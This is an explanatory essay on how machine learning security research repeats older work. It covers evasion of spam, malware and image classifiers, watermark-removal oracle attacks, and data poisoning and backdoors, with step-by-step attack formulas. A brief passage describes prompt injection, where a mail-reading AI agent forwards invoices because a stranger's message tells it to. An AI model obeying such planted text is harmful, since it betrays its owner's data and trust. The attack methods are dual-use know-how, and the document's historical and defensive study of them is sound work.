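# How machine learning safety research rediscovers older security literatures

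## Four security problems and the communities that studied them

Computer security is the study of how to keep a system working as intended while someone is trying to make it fail. Between the late 1980s and about 2010, researchers in security and two related fields, cryptography and signal processing, published methods for getting messages past automatic filters, corrupting the data that filters learn from, removing hidden marks from images and music, and using a program's permissions against its owner. Machine learning researchers later encountered the same problems in neural networks and language models, often without using the earlier work.

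Two papers describe the overlap. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, ten years earlier than a growing number of papers assumed, and says that research on neural networks has since rediscovered well-known phenomena. Biggio and Roli are hardly neutral, since some of the overlooked papers are their own, but they give titles and dates that anyone can check. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) reports that people who attack classifiers and people who attack digital watermarks had developed similar methods in parallel without noticing.

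### The four problems

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "legitimate mail". During training, an algorithm uses examples that usually come with the right label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained classifier then categorizes new, unlabelled inputs. A neural network is a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, sometimes with billions of parameters. It can classify inputs or produce images or text. A language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an agent as software that interacts with its environment and takes self-directed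 actions toward a goal that someone else has set. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line.

Evasion was the first of the four problems to trouble learned classifiers. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier misjudges it. Spammers, for example, get messages past filters by misspelling words that are common in spam and adding words that are common in legitimate mail. People who work on neural networks usually call the altered input an adversarial example. In one well-known case, researchers altered a stop sign so that a vision system classified it as a speed limit sign.

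An opponent can also attack the filter through its training data. Suppose a company retrains its filter every week on the messages that staff report as junk. A rival sends the staff junk full of ordinary trade terms, the staff report it, and after the next retraining the filter starts to block real orders. This is called data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. Large language models are vulnerable to it because they learn partly from the open internet, where anyone can plant a page. Poisoned data may also create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

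A record company can watermark a song by adding a faint, noise-like pattern to the recording. Listeners cannot hear the pattern, but a detector that holds a copy of it can measure how closely the recording matches. A pirate wants to remove the watermark without ruining the song. The field of digital watermarking developed around this contest. Its successor is the watermarking of AI output, where a language model's choice of words can carry a statistical pattern that a detector recognises.

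The remaining case involves a program with more privileges than the person using it. For example, an office print service may be able to open any file on the company's machines. If a clerk who isn't allowed to read the salary file asks the service to print it, the service does. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. An AI agent that reads its owner's mail is in a similar position. A stranger might send a message containing the sentence "forward the last ten invoices to this address", and the agent might do so. This is a prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction.

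Between ten and thirty-four years separate the early work on each problem from its newer form.

| Problem | Early published work | Newer form |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2004, spam filters | 2014, neural networks that recognise images |
| Data poisoning | 2006, detection of computer worms; 2008, spam filters | 2017, backdoors in neural networks |
| Removal of hidden marks | 1990s, images, music and video | 2023, text from language models |
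| Misused permissions | 1988, the confused deputy | 2022, prompt injection |

### Decision boundaries

Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for every word in a message (+2 for "free", +2 for "prize" and −1.5 for "meeting") and blocks anything that scores 3 or more. A message with "free" and "prize" scores 4, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score drops to 2.5 and the message passes. The spammer has moved the message across the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs a classifier or detector accepts from those it rejects. Likewise, an image or a sound is a list of N numbers, so it is a point in N-dimensional space, and the boundary runs through that space.

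Quiring and colleagues put this in a formula. Write *x* for the original input, *f* for the classifier and *w* for its parameters. The attacker looks for the change *t* with the smallest cost *d(t)* for which

*f_w(x + t) = y\**,

where *y\** is the answer the attacker wants. Now let *x* be a marked song, *w* the hidden pattern and *y\** the answer "no mark". The formula describes the pirate's problem without further alteration. The two boundaries may have quite different shapes, as Quiring and colleagues point out, and what the problems share is the strategy for crossing them.

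Data poisoning also fits this picture, except that the attacker moves the boundary instead of changing the later input. The print service does not fit, because it misclassified nothing and printed exactly the file that the clerk named. Its error concerned whose authority it was acting on, so a theorem about boundaries does not automatically apply to confused deputies.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

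A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In Biggio and Roli's version, the attacker may want to get one bad input through while the system otherwise runs normally, make the system useless for everybody, or extract private information from it. Some attackers can alter the training data, while others can alter only the inputs the system receives after training. Practical constraints also limit the changes an attacker can make. For example, a virus writer who edits a program to get past a detector still needs it to work as a virus.

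Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the learning algorithm and the parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost none of this and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. A detector or model that an attacker can query repeatedly without seeing inside it is called an oracle. Biggio and Roli object that "black box" overstates the attacker's ignorance, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of pictures it was trained on.

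Researchers spend much of their effort on attackers who know everything about a system, although black-box attacks are more realistic. Vassilev and colleagues give the usual reason, which is to test the system against the worst case. Cryptographers adopted that approach long ago. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, including that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, who gave the study of ciphers a theoretical basis, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Keys are easy to replace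 because an army can change them overnight, whereas replacing every cipher machine takes years.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. It is less clear how to apply this to a learned classifier such as a spam filter, which has nothing comparable to the hidden pattern that serves as a watermark detector's key. The filter's owner can retrain it after a leak, but a new filter trained on similar mail will probably learn a similar decision boundary. Keeping the parameters secret may not help much either. Biggio and Roli report that an attacker can train a stand-in classifier on similar data, build inputs that fool it, and expect many of them to fool the real one.

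Another difference is that cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, whereas Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for widely used learning algorithms. They say that people adopt most defences because they seem to work. For machine learning, the principle therefore serves mainly as a rule for testing. The tester should assume an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

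### Who did the work

Computer security researchers studied spam, worms and permissions. Signal processing engineers, who treat sound and images as sequences of numbers, did much of the work on watermarks. The habit of writing down what an attacker knows came from cryptography. Machine learning researchers were also involved early. NIPS, one of their main conferences, hosted a workshop on adversarial environments for computer security in 2007, and AISec, a workshop series on artificial intelligence and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017.

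The research community grew enormously after 2014. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years on adversarial examples and defences against them. Vassilev and colleagues reported more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. The two counts cover different things, but by 2024 the literature was large enough that a newcomer could read for months without encountering anything written before 2014.

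*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the rise of AI safety research to the mid-2000s and to worries that hypothetical systems more capable than people might not share human values or might be impossible to control. Researchers were not mainly concerned with human attackers.

### Safety and security

Broadly, safety means avoiding harm of any kind, and security means resisting an opponent. Lin and colleagues use "safety" only for avoiding harm that nobody intends. Their example is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and if the two numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs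 a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the text and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

The example also shows why good results on safety tests are weak evidence of security. A fault that random noise triggers once in a billion messages hardly matters on a noisy line, but an opponent who knows where the fault is can trigger it every time.

A security failure can cause a safety failure, and the reverse also happens. Someone who hijacks a self-driving car has breached its security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. An agent that trusts whatever it reads has a safety flaw even without an attacker, and prompt injection exploits that flaw. People also use the two terms inconsistently. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter. Two groups can therefore work on the same problem under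 different names, and a search for one name will miss papers that use only the other.

### Four ways an old and a new result can be related

A new result can resemble an old one for several reasons. The sociologist Robert Merton studied such cases across the sciences. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he distinguished discoveries made at nearly the same time from those in which a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery someone else made years earlier.

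A rediscovery here is a later result that repeats a published attack, defence or limit but was reached without using the earlier work. Merton compared the first discovery to a signal lost in noise, which someone has to send again. In a simultaneous discovery, by contrast, neither side had a fair chance to read the other's work. Biggio and Roli describe two attacks on neural networks in these terms. One came from their own group, which wanted to evade malware detectors, and the other from a group led by Christian Szegedy, which wanted to understand what the networks had learned.

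Knowing reuse is when later authors take up an earlier finding and say so. When the finding comes from another research community, this is knowledge transfer. For example, Quiring and colleagues took a defence from watermarking that keeps track of earlier queries and used it to make it harder to copy a machine learning model by querying it.

The remaining case is resemblance, where the old result does not really contain the new one. Alfred North Whitehead warned in 1916 that everything of importance "has been said before by somebody who did not discover it", a line that Molinsky's *Quotations in Context* traces to a presidential address. The security researcher David Evans (2018) told a workshop audience that the general problem of adversarial examples had been central to information security for thousands of years. He is right about the general problem, since forgers have always tried to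 get past inspectors, but no ancient account of forgery explains how to compute the smallest change that makes a neural network misread an image.

Dates are the easiest evidence to check, and a gap of ten years rules out simultaneous discovery. A citation proves that the authors knew the earlier work by the time they published, though a reviewer may have pointed it out after they had finished their experiments. A missing citation proves less, because authors leave out things they know and stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge. The authors' own statements can settle whether they knew the earlier work, and Merton adds letters, diaries and notebooks as evidence. He also found that biographers often call scientists indifferent to priority and then, a few pages later, describe them fighting over it, so authors' statements about their own work need a second source where one exists.

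None of this helps to identify superficial resemblances, which requires comparing the threat models and trying the old method on the new problem. The likeness is real if the method works after little more than a change of notation, as the borrowed watermarking defence did.

Independent discovery is common enough that one or two cases would need no special explanation. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, and there are thousands in the history of science, according to Merton. Repetition can also be useful. Merton argued that other scientists may not take up a discovery just because it has been published, and that they are more likely to notice one made several times.

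## Fooling a classifier: from spam filters to adversarial images

An intrusion detector looks for signs that someone has broken into a computer and is doing harm. Some detectors learn what normal activity looks like, and *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how an intruder could imitate that activity.

Their target was pH, a detector that monitors the system calls programs make, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. During a training period, pH records the sequences of six consecutive calls that a program normally produces. Later it counts the sequences that are missing from its record and slows the program down more as the count rises.

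Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder knew how the detector, pH, worked and could guess most of its record, because the same software behaves similarly on any machine. They wrote *A* for the set of call sequences that pH accepts and *M* for the set that achieve the intruder's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when *A* and *M* overlap. *M* includes many versions of the same attack, because the intruder can pad it with calls that do nothing, such as a request to open a file that doesn't exist. pH doesn't check whether a call succeeds, so the padding looks like ordinary activity.

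Wagner and Soto tried this on a published attack against a file server. Their first search failed because pH's record offered no way to reach three of the calls the attack relied on. They then changed the goal from opening a command line to adding an administrator's account to the password file. After a few hours they had a sequence of well over a hundred calls, eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence matched the learned record completely, but they did not build a working intrusion around it. They also complained that intrusion detection had no tradition of studying attacks, whereas cryptographers expected people to learn codebreaking before designing codes.

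Fingerprint readers had a similar problem. *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002) describes fake fingers made of gelatin, using moulds taken from live fingers or from prints left on glass. Eleven fingerprint devices accepted the fakes at very high rates. In a talk that May, Matsumoto (2002) argued that biometric systems need testing against fraud as well as for accuracy.

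### Spam filters

Spammers were by then attacking learned filters every day, by adding words common in legitimate mail or using fewer words common in spam. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) thought these were the only two ways past a Bayesian filter, which judges a message by how often its words have appeared in each kind of mail. He was not worried yet, because his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam.

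Both tricks lower the weighted sum that a linear filter computes:

*g(x) = w · x + b*

Here *x* lists how many times each word occurs, *w* holds the weight of each word, and *b*, the bias, is a constant that acts as a threshold. A message passes if its score is below 0. Suppose a message contains two spam words with weights +2.0 and +1.5, and the bias is −1.0. The score is 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds two good words with weights −1.2 and −1.4, the score falls to −0.1 and the message passes with both spam words still in it.

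The spammer has to find out which words are good. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, tried this on his own mailbox and described the results at a conference in early 2004. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train an "evil" filter that learned which additions helped. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes the BBC's account of the experiment. Researchers soon developed a theory of attacks that repeatedly query a classifier.

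Biggio and Roli credit Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek (2005) with the first systematic attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker wants to change few words, to keep the message readable, and so starts with those whose weights are largest in either direction. Before 2010, researchers proposed defences that trained filters to have more even weights. If no good word in the example had a weight below −0.5, the spammer would need six of them instead of two. Dalvi and colleagues instead simulated attacks, retrained the filter on the results, and repeated the process.

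### The PDF detectors

By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some thought nonlinear ones might be harder to evade. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) seemed to confirm this. A PDF file is a tree of nested objects, and the paper's detector classifies a file by which paths its tree contains. In the laboratory it caught more malicious files than any of 43 commercial antivirus engines, which could scan the files but not run them.

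The detector used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that tries to leave as wide a gap as possible between two classes. A linear SVM computes a score just as the spam filter does. Šrndić and Laskov also used an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares a new file with stored training files:

*g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b*

Each *xᵢ* is a training file, *yᵢ* is +1 if the file is malicious and −1 if it is benign, and *αᵢ* is its weight from training. The constant *γ* sets how quickly a file's influence fades with distance. Only nearby files have much influence, so the decision boundary can curve.

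Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about it and could add material to a file but not remove any, since removing parts of a malicious PDF tends to break it. They took the file that the classifier most confidently judged benign and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. This cut the accuracy of a linear SVM to about 50%, but the RBF version missed only 30 files, up from 28 before the attack. They reported a success rate of 0.025%, although two additional misses in 5,000 files is 0.04%.

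The two formulas suggest why. In a linear model, a benign feature lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains, so enough of them will outweigh any malicious features. The RBF score depends on the whole file's distance from the stored examples, so a malicious file with many benign features added may still be far from any benign file.

Šrndić and Laskov admitted that they had no rigorous explanation. They guessed that the nonlinear transformation was mathematically hard to invert, and concluded that the classifier's robustness must come from its nonlinearity. Their own field trial gave some reason for doubt. In one week, the detector missed 1,842 files with identical structure because they fell just on the wrong side of the boundary. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that a program for generating random variants had produced these files, so they had probably got through without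 anyone working out how to cross the boundary.

Biggio and Roli recall wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. Nobody has to invert the transformation to do this. The attacker only needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature increases. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published such an attack later that year, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. They took their inspiration from a technique for kernel classifiers that Polina Golland had published at NIPS in 2002. They stated the attacker's problem as

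minimise *g(x)* subject to *d(x, x₀) ≤ D*,

where *x₀* is the original malicious file, *d* measures how much the attacker has changed it and *D* is the most the attacker can change. For PDF files they also required *x ≥ x₀*, since new objects are easy to insert and old ones hard to remove.

The attack starts at *x₀*, computes the gradient and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step exceeds the limit, the attack moves back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score stops falling. For a linear classifier the gradient is *w* everywhere, so the attack adds the same keyword again and again until it reaches a cap, then turns to the next. For the RBF kernel the gradient is

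*∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)*,

and following it downhill pushes the file away from malicious examples and towards benign ones.

The attack can get stuck, because a neural network's score may be almost flat far from the boundary and then there is no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files:

minimise *g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)*.

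The sum runs over *n* legitimate files, *k* is a function that decreases with distance at a rate set by *h*, and *λ* sets the weight given to resemblance. They called this the mimicry component, a term borrowed from intrusion detection.

They tested the attack on classifiers that count how often about 100 keywords appear in a PDF, tuned to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear SVM. The RBF SVM took more added keywords to fool but also failed. Neural networks still caught most malicious files under the plain version of the attack, but missed many more once the attack included the mimicry term. An attacker who had only 100 sample files and the target's labels for them did nearly as well as one who knew everything about the target.

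This did not show that the 2013 detector could be evaded, since the new attack targeted keyword counts and the detector used paths. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Evans and his students attacked two detectors, one of them a descendant of the path-based design, with a cruder method. They made random changes to malicious files and opened each variant in Adobe Reader to check that it still did harm. One simple insertion was enough to get 162 of the 500 original files past detection.

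### Changes too small to see

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on networks that recognise photographs, looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image:

minimise *d(x, x′)* subject to *f(x′) ≠ f(x)*.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected to see meaningful changes to the images, such as a different background or an altered part of the object. The actual changes were almost invisible.

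In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's paper, says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it. He calls the two groups' discoveries concurrent. Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 and Szegedy's went online late that year, but Goodfellow has an e-mail from 2012 that mentions Szegedy's result. The e-mail supports Biggio and Roli's view that the discovery was simultaneous, since Szegedy had the result before any gradient attack had been published.

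Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014 that works even for a linear model. Suppose an image has *N* pixel values and the attacker may change each by at most *ε*. The best choice is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by *ε* and lower every pixel with a negative weight by *ε*. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

*ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_N|)*.

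The change to each pixel is at most *ε*, but the combined effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each weight has size 0.01 and *ε* is 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the attack moves the score by about 6. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.016, because most of the effects cancel out. The same attack on a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would move the score by only 0.03.

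The argument depends on the weights not shrinking too fast as images get larger. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, the attacker's advantage still grows, but if they shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, it disappears. Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over short distances, which is enough for the fast gradient sign method to work. In this method, the attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.

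Spammers try to shift the same weighted sum, but their limit is on the total number of changes. Their best plan is to concentrate those changes on the words with the largest weights, which moves the score by at most the total times the largest weight. More even weights help against spam because they make the largest one smaller. But if the overall length of *w* stays fixed, even weights also make the sum of their sizes as large as possible, and an image attacker exploits that sum. Using the old spam defence unchanged on images could therefore have made a classifier easier to fool. Biggio and Roli cite a theorem by Xu and colleagues showing that, for linear SVMs, each way of penalising large weights during training is equivalent to preparing for a particular kind of worst-case change to the input.

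### Minimal change and maximum confidence

Szegedy's attacker changes the input as little as possible to cross the boundary, while Biggio's uses all the change the limit allows to get as far past it as possible. In the spam example, the message with two good words scores −0.1 and barely passes, so the filter's owner can block it again by lowering the threshold to −0.2. If the limit allows two more good words worth −1.0 each, the spammer can send a message that scores −2.1, which still passes after small threshold changes. Extra distance also helps when the attacker has built the message against a stand-in for the filter and can't be sure where the real boundary lies.

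Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve minimal changes. They want to judge a classifier's security by a curve showing how often it fails as the attacker is allowed larger changes, and they argue that minimal changes reveal only an average. That argument goes too far, because anyone who knows the smallest successful change for each test image can draw the whole curve. A change within a limit *D* can fool the classifier on an image exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than *D*. Biggio and Roli's point is stronger when the attacker doesn't know the classifier exactly, or when a defence blocks inputs close to the boundary.

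### Whether the field began in 2014

Biggio and Roli base their case against a 2014 starting date on a chronology that begins with the spam attacks of 2004 and 2005, includes a general classification of attacks on learning systems by Marco Barreno and colleagues in 2006, and ends with the PDF attacks of 2013. Machine learning researchers had access to much of this work. Both spam papers appeared at KDD, a data mining conference. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis presented a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning on classifiers that still work when some input features are missing, with worst-case guarantees.

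Agreement from outside Biggio's group carries more weight. Goodfellow accepts that Biggio's paper came out first. He also co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018), which refers to a long history of work on machine learning security and urges machine learning researchers to build on it.

Some of the claims about what came first are weaker. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes the 2013 attack as the first to show that learning algorithms are vulnerable to evasion by optimisation. But Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2013 that earlier work had already dealt with evasion for linear classifiers and some others with convex boundaries, and they presented their own method as an extension to nonlinear ones. Biggio and Roli also say that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples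 on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms, but the demonstration in that paper, which turns a 3 into an image classified as a 7, attacks a linear SVM.

Some of the rediscoveries Biggio and Roli list are also more convincing than others. The strongest is probably adversarial training, which means training a neural network on attacks against itself. Dalvi and colleagues had done something similar with spam filters ten years earlier, although the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the later researchers were unaware of their work. Biggio and Roli also claim the first experiment in which an attack built on a stand-in classifier worked on the real one, but Goodfellow credits Szegedy's group with first observing this. The two papers came out within months of each other, so this looks like another part of the simultaneous discovery. The third example, taking a gradient step and then moving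 back within the limit, is a standard technique in optimisation that two groups could easily have picked up from a textbook.

Deep learning added a kind of failure in which a person and a network are given the same pixels and disagree about what the photograph shows. Earlier attacks also used changes that people don't notice, such as extra keywords in a PDF's code, but the reader saw only the displayed page while the detector examined the code. The networks' failures were also more surprising because the networks were so good. Goodfellow notes that until about 2013, when networks began to match people on several benchmarks, mistakes were normal and few researchers found an extra one interesting.

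The scale was also new. The PDF experiments used 1,000 files and about 100 features, while the image attacks worked on networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories. The image attacks also transferred between networks. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment in which researchers built images to fool four large networks at once, then showed them to a fifth, which classified at most 6% of them correctly.

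### Who would attack this way?

Many later papers turned the setup of Szegedy's group into a threat model in which the attacker receives an ordinary image and may change it only slightly, for example by at most *ε* per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues examined the examples these papers gave to justify this limit and found no real case in which an attacker needed the change to be imperceptible. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could print a subtly altered number plate, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph is simpler and still works if a person checks the picture. Someone trying to pass a guarded checkpoint as another person would do better with a good mask than with special glasses that fool only the camera. The gelatin fingers of 2002 also had no need to be imperceptible, since they only had to fool a sensor.

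Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends ordinary, unaltered images and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds that the attacker can then send that same image every time. Many of the published defences against small changes to images made classifiers worse on ordinary images, and so made this attack easier. Goodfellow also calculates that one defence for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is worth the lost accuracy only if the classifier's owner expects attacks on at least 7.1% of inputs.

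Gilmer and colleagues then tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, a classifier that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged, and altered the rest of the background without limit. People could still read the digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

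For contrast, they praised a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built after noticing that real spammers were misspelling suspicious words. The filter wasn't secure against every attack, but it dealt with one that people were actually using.

Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a classifier with more errors should be easier to attack. In a dissent included in their paper, he replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. The errors found by the fast gradient sign method make up a vanishingly small share of all possible images, yet an attacker can find one almost every time.

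Goodfellow also defended the small-change limit as a tool for basic research. Testing a classifier on altered images requires the right label for each one, and asking people is slow and expensive. If an altered image is close enough to one with a known label, that label should still apply, and a program can do the scoring. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game, not a model of real attacks. He, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues reported that by 2018 the best solutions had not. Vassilev and colleagues noted that most defences still lacked proofs in 2025.

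Evans proposed dropping the distance limit altogether. On his definition, an altered input *x′* is an adversarial example if the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants and the behaviour that matters is the same as before:

*f(x′) = t* and *B(x′) = B(x)*.

For malware, *B* is what the program does when it runs, which a researcher can check automatically by running the program on an isolated machine, as Evans's group did with its PDF files. For photographs, *B* is what a person sees, which is much harder to check automatically. The definition is close to the one Wagner and Soto used in 2002, when they searched for sequences of system calls that the detector would accept and that would still do what the intruder wanted.

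## Finding a hidden boundary by asking questions

An attacker who follows a gradient needs the classifier's formula or a substitute for it. A pirate with a marked film and a recorder that refuses to copy marked films has only a yes-or-no oracle: the recorder either copies a given version of the film or refuses. Each answer reveals very little, but the pirate can choose which versions to try and so narrow down where the boundary lies.

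Take the simplest watermark detector that Quiring and colleagues describe. Like a linear spam filter, it computes a weighted sum, here of pixels with secret weights *wᵢ*, and it reports a mark if the sum exceeds a threshold *η*. The attacker greys out parts of a marked image until the detector is about to lose the mark, so that the score *s* is just above *η*. From there, the attacker changes a single pixel by *aᵢ*, just enough to flip the answer, which means that

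*s + aᵢwᵢ = η*, or *wᵢ = (η − s)/aᵢ*.

The attacker doesn't know *η − s*, but it is the same for every pixel, so the attacker can calculate all the weights from the measured changes, up to a common factor. If one pixel flips the answer after a change of 2 and another only after a change of 6, the first has three times the weight.

Binary search finds each *aᵢ*. The attacker tries the middle of the possible range, sees which half contains the flip, and repeats. Twenty questions narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width. A 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels, so finding them all takes 16,384 × 20 = 327,680 questions. The attacker can then remove the mark by changing every pixel in proportion to its weight, using one more binary search to find how large the change must be.

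A program that queried a recorder at home 100 times a second would finish the search in under an hour. The same search would take about thirty years against an online detector that allowed 30 queries a day, as one watermarking contest did at first.

Attackers can reduce the number of questions they need in several ways. If the detector returns its score instead of yes or no, one question per pixel is enough. Attackers who know that the mark sits in certain frequencies can ignore the rest of the image. They can also change many pixels at once in random directions, estimate the slope roughly from a few questions, take a step, and measure again. Or they can train a substitute model on the detector's answers and develop most of the attack offline.

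### Watermark detectors as oracles

In the late 1990s the DVD consortium wanted players that would not record films marked "never copy", so anyone who bought one would own a detector for the mark. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, warned that an attacker could make small changes to an image until a public decoder no longer found the mark. They credited the idea to Adrian Perrig's diploma dissertation from early 1997. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz also presented a paper on public watermarks and tampering at an image processing conference in 1997, which Quiring and colleagues cite for the oracle attack.

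In 1998 Linnartz and Marten van Dijk analysed the attack mathematically and suggested randomising the detection process. Another option was to make detection slow. Petitcolas and colleagues found neither satisfactory unless the detector was inside tamper-resistant hardware. They expected public watermarks to depend on such hardware or on a central service that reads marks for everyone. Oracles remained useful to attackers, and one helped researchers analyse the music industry's test watermarks, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker (2006).

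The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which Pedro Comesaña and colleagues published in 2006, works even if the attacker has no idea what formula the detector uses. The attacker looks for the *t* that minimises

*d(h(t))*,

where *t* is a change to the image, *h* stretches or shrinks *t* until the altered image lies exactly on the decision boundary, and *d* measures the size of the result. Only *h* requires the oracle, and it is just a binary search. The attack starts in a random direction, nudges one component of *t*, searches for the boundary again and records how much nearer or farther it is. After doing this for every component, the attacker knows which way to turn to find a closer part of the boundary.

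If the boundary is flat, one round finds the smallest possible change, using about the number of queries worked out above. Curved boundaries take more rounds. The attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change only for convex boundaries, but Quiring and colleagues note that people have used it against polynomial and even fractal ones.

### The Break Our Watermarking System contest

The contest gave participants three months, three marked images and an online detector. The organisers kept the watermark's design secret in the first phase and published it for the second. Westfeld (2006), who took part, writes that the aim was to learn how weak the system was and perhaps discover new attacks, rather than to prove it unbreakable.

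Participants had to remove the marks while keeping the images as close as possible to the originals. The organisers measured closeness in decibels, where a higher number means a smaller change. The minimum of 30 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels out of 256.

Many participants used sensitivity attacks, but Craver, Atakli and Yu worked out how the watermark was made before attacking it, as they describe in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (2007). They submitted images so badly damaged that no watermark should have survived. If the detector still found one, the damage must have missed the features that carried it. One such image suggested that the watermark used the same transform as JPEG files, which cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns. The team then deleted patterns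 until they had isolated the twelve per block that the watermark used.

Designers normally want a watermark to be robust. Craver and colleagues treat extreme robustness, which they call "super-robustness", as a security weakness, because a watermark that survives one strange kind of damage unusually well reveals its design.

To remove the mark, they zeroed the strongest coefficients (the numbers that say how much of each pattern a block contains) until the detector could no longer find it. They then restored the coefficients one by one, zeroing again any that made the mark detectable. Later they found that amplifying coefficients did less visible damage than zeroing them. In the first image, multiplying four of the 49,152 coefficients by 3.55 was enough to remove the mark, which made them suspect a flaw in the detector. They finished the first phase with the best average, 39.22 dB, or a typical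 error of just under 3 levels. Andreas Westfeld won the second phase with 58.07 dB, or about a third of a level, which is close to the rounding error from digitising a picture.

Craver and colleagues also automated their method. On their own test detector, the automated version needed about 1,000 questions just to estimate the detection threshold. They say a person who knows the common watermark designs can deduce far more with dozens of questions. This is a strong practical argument for Kerckhoffs's principle, since keeping the contest's design secret added very little to the attacker's work.

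### Copying a model through its interface

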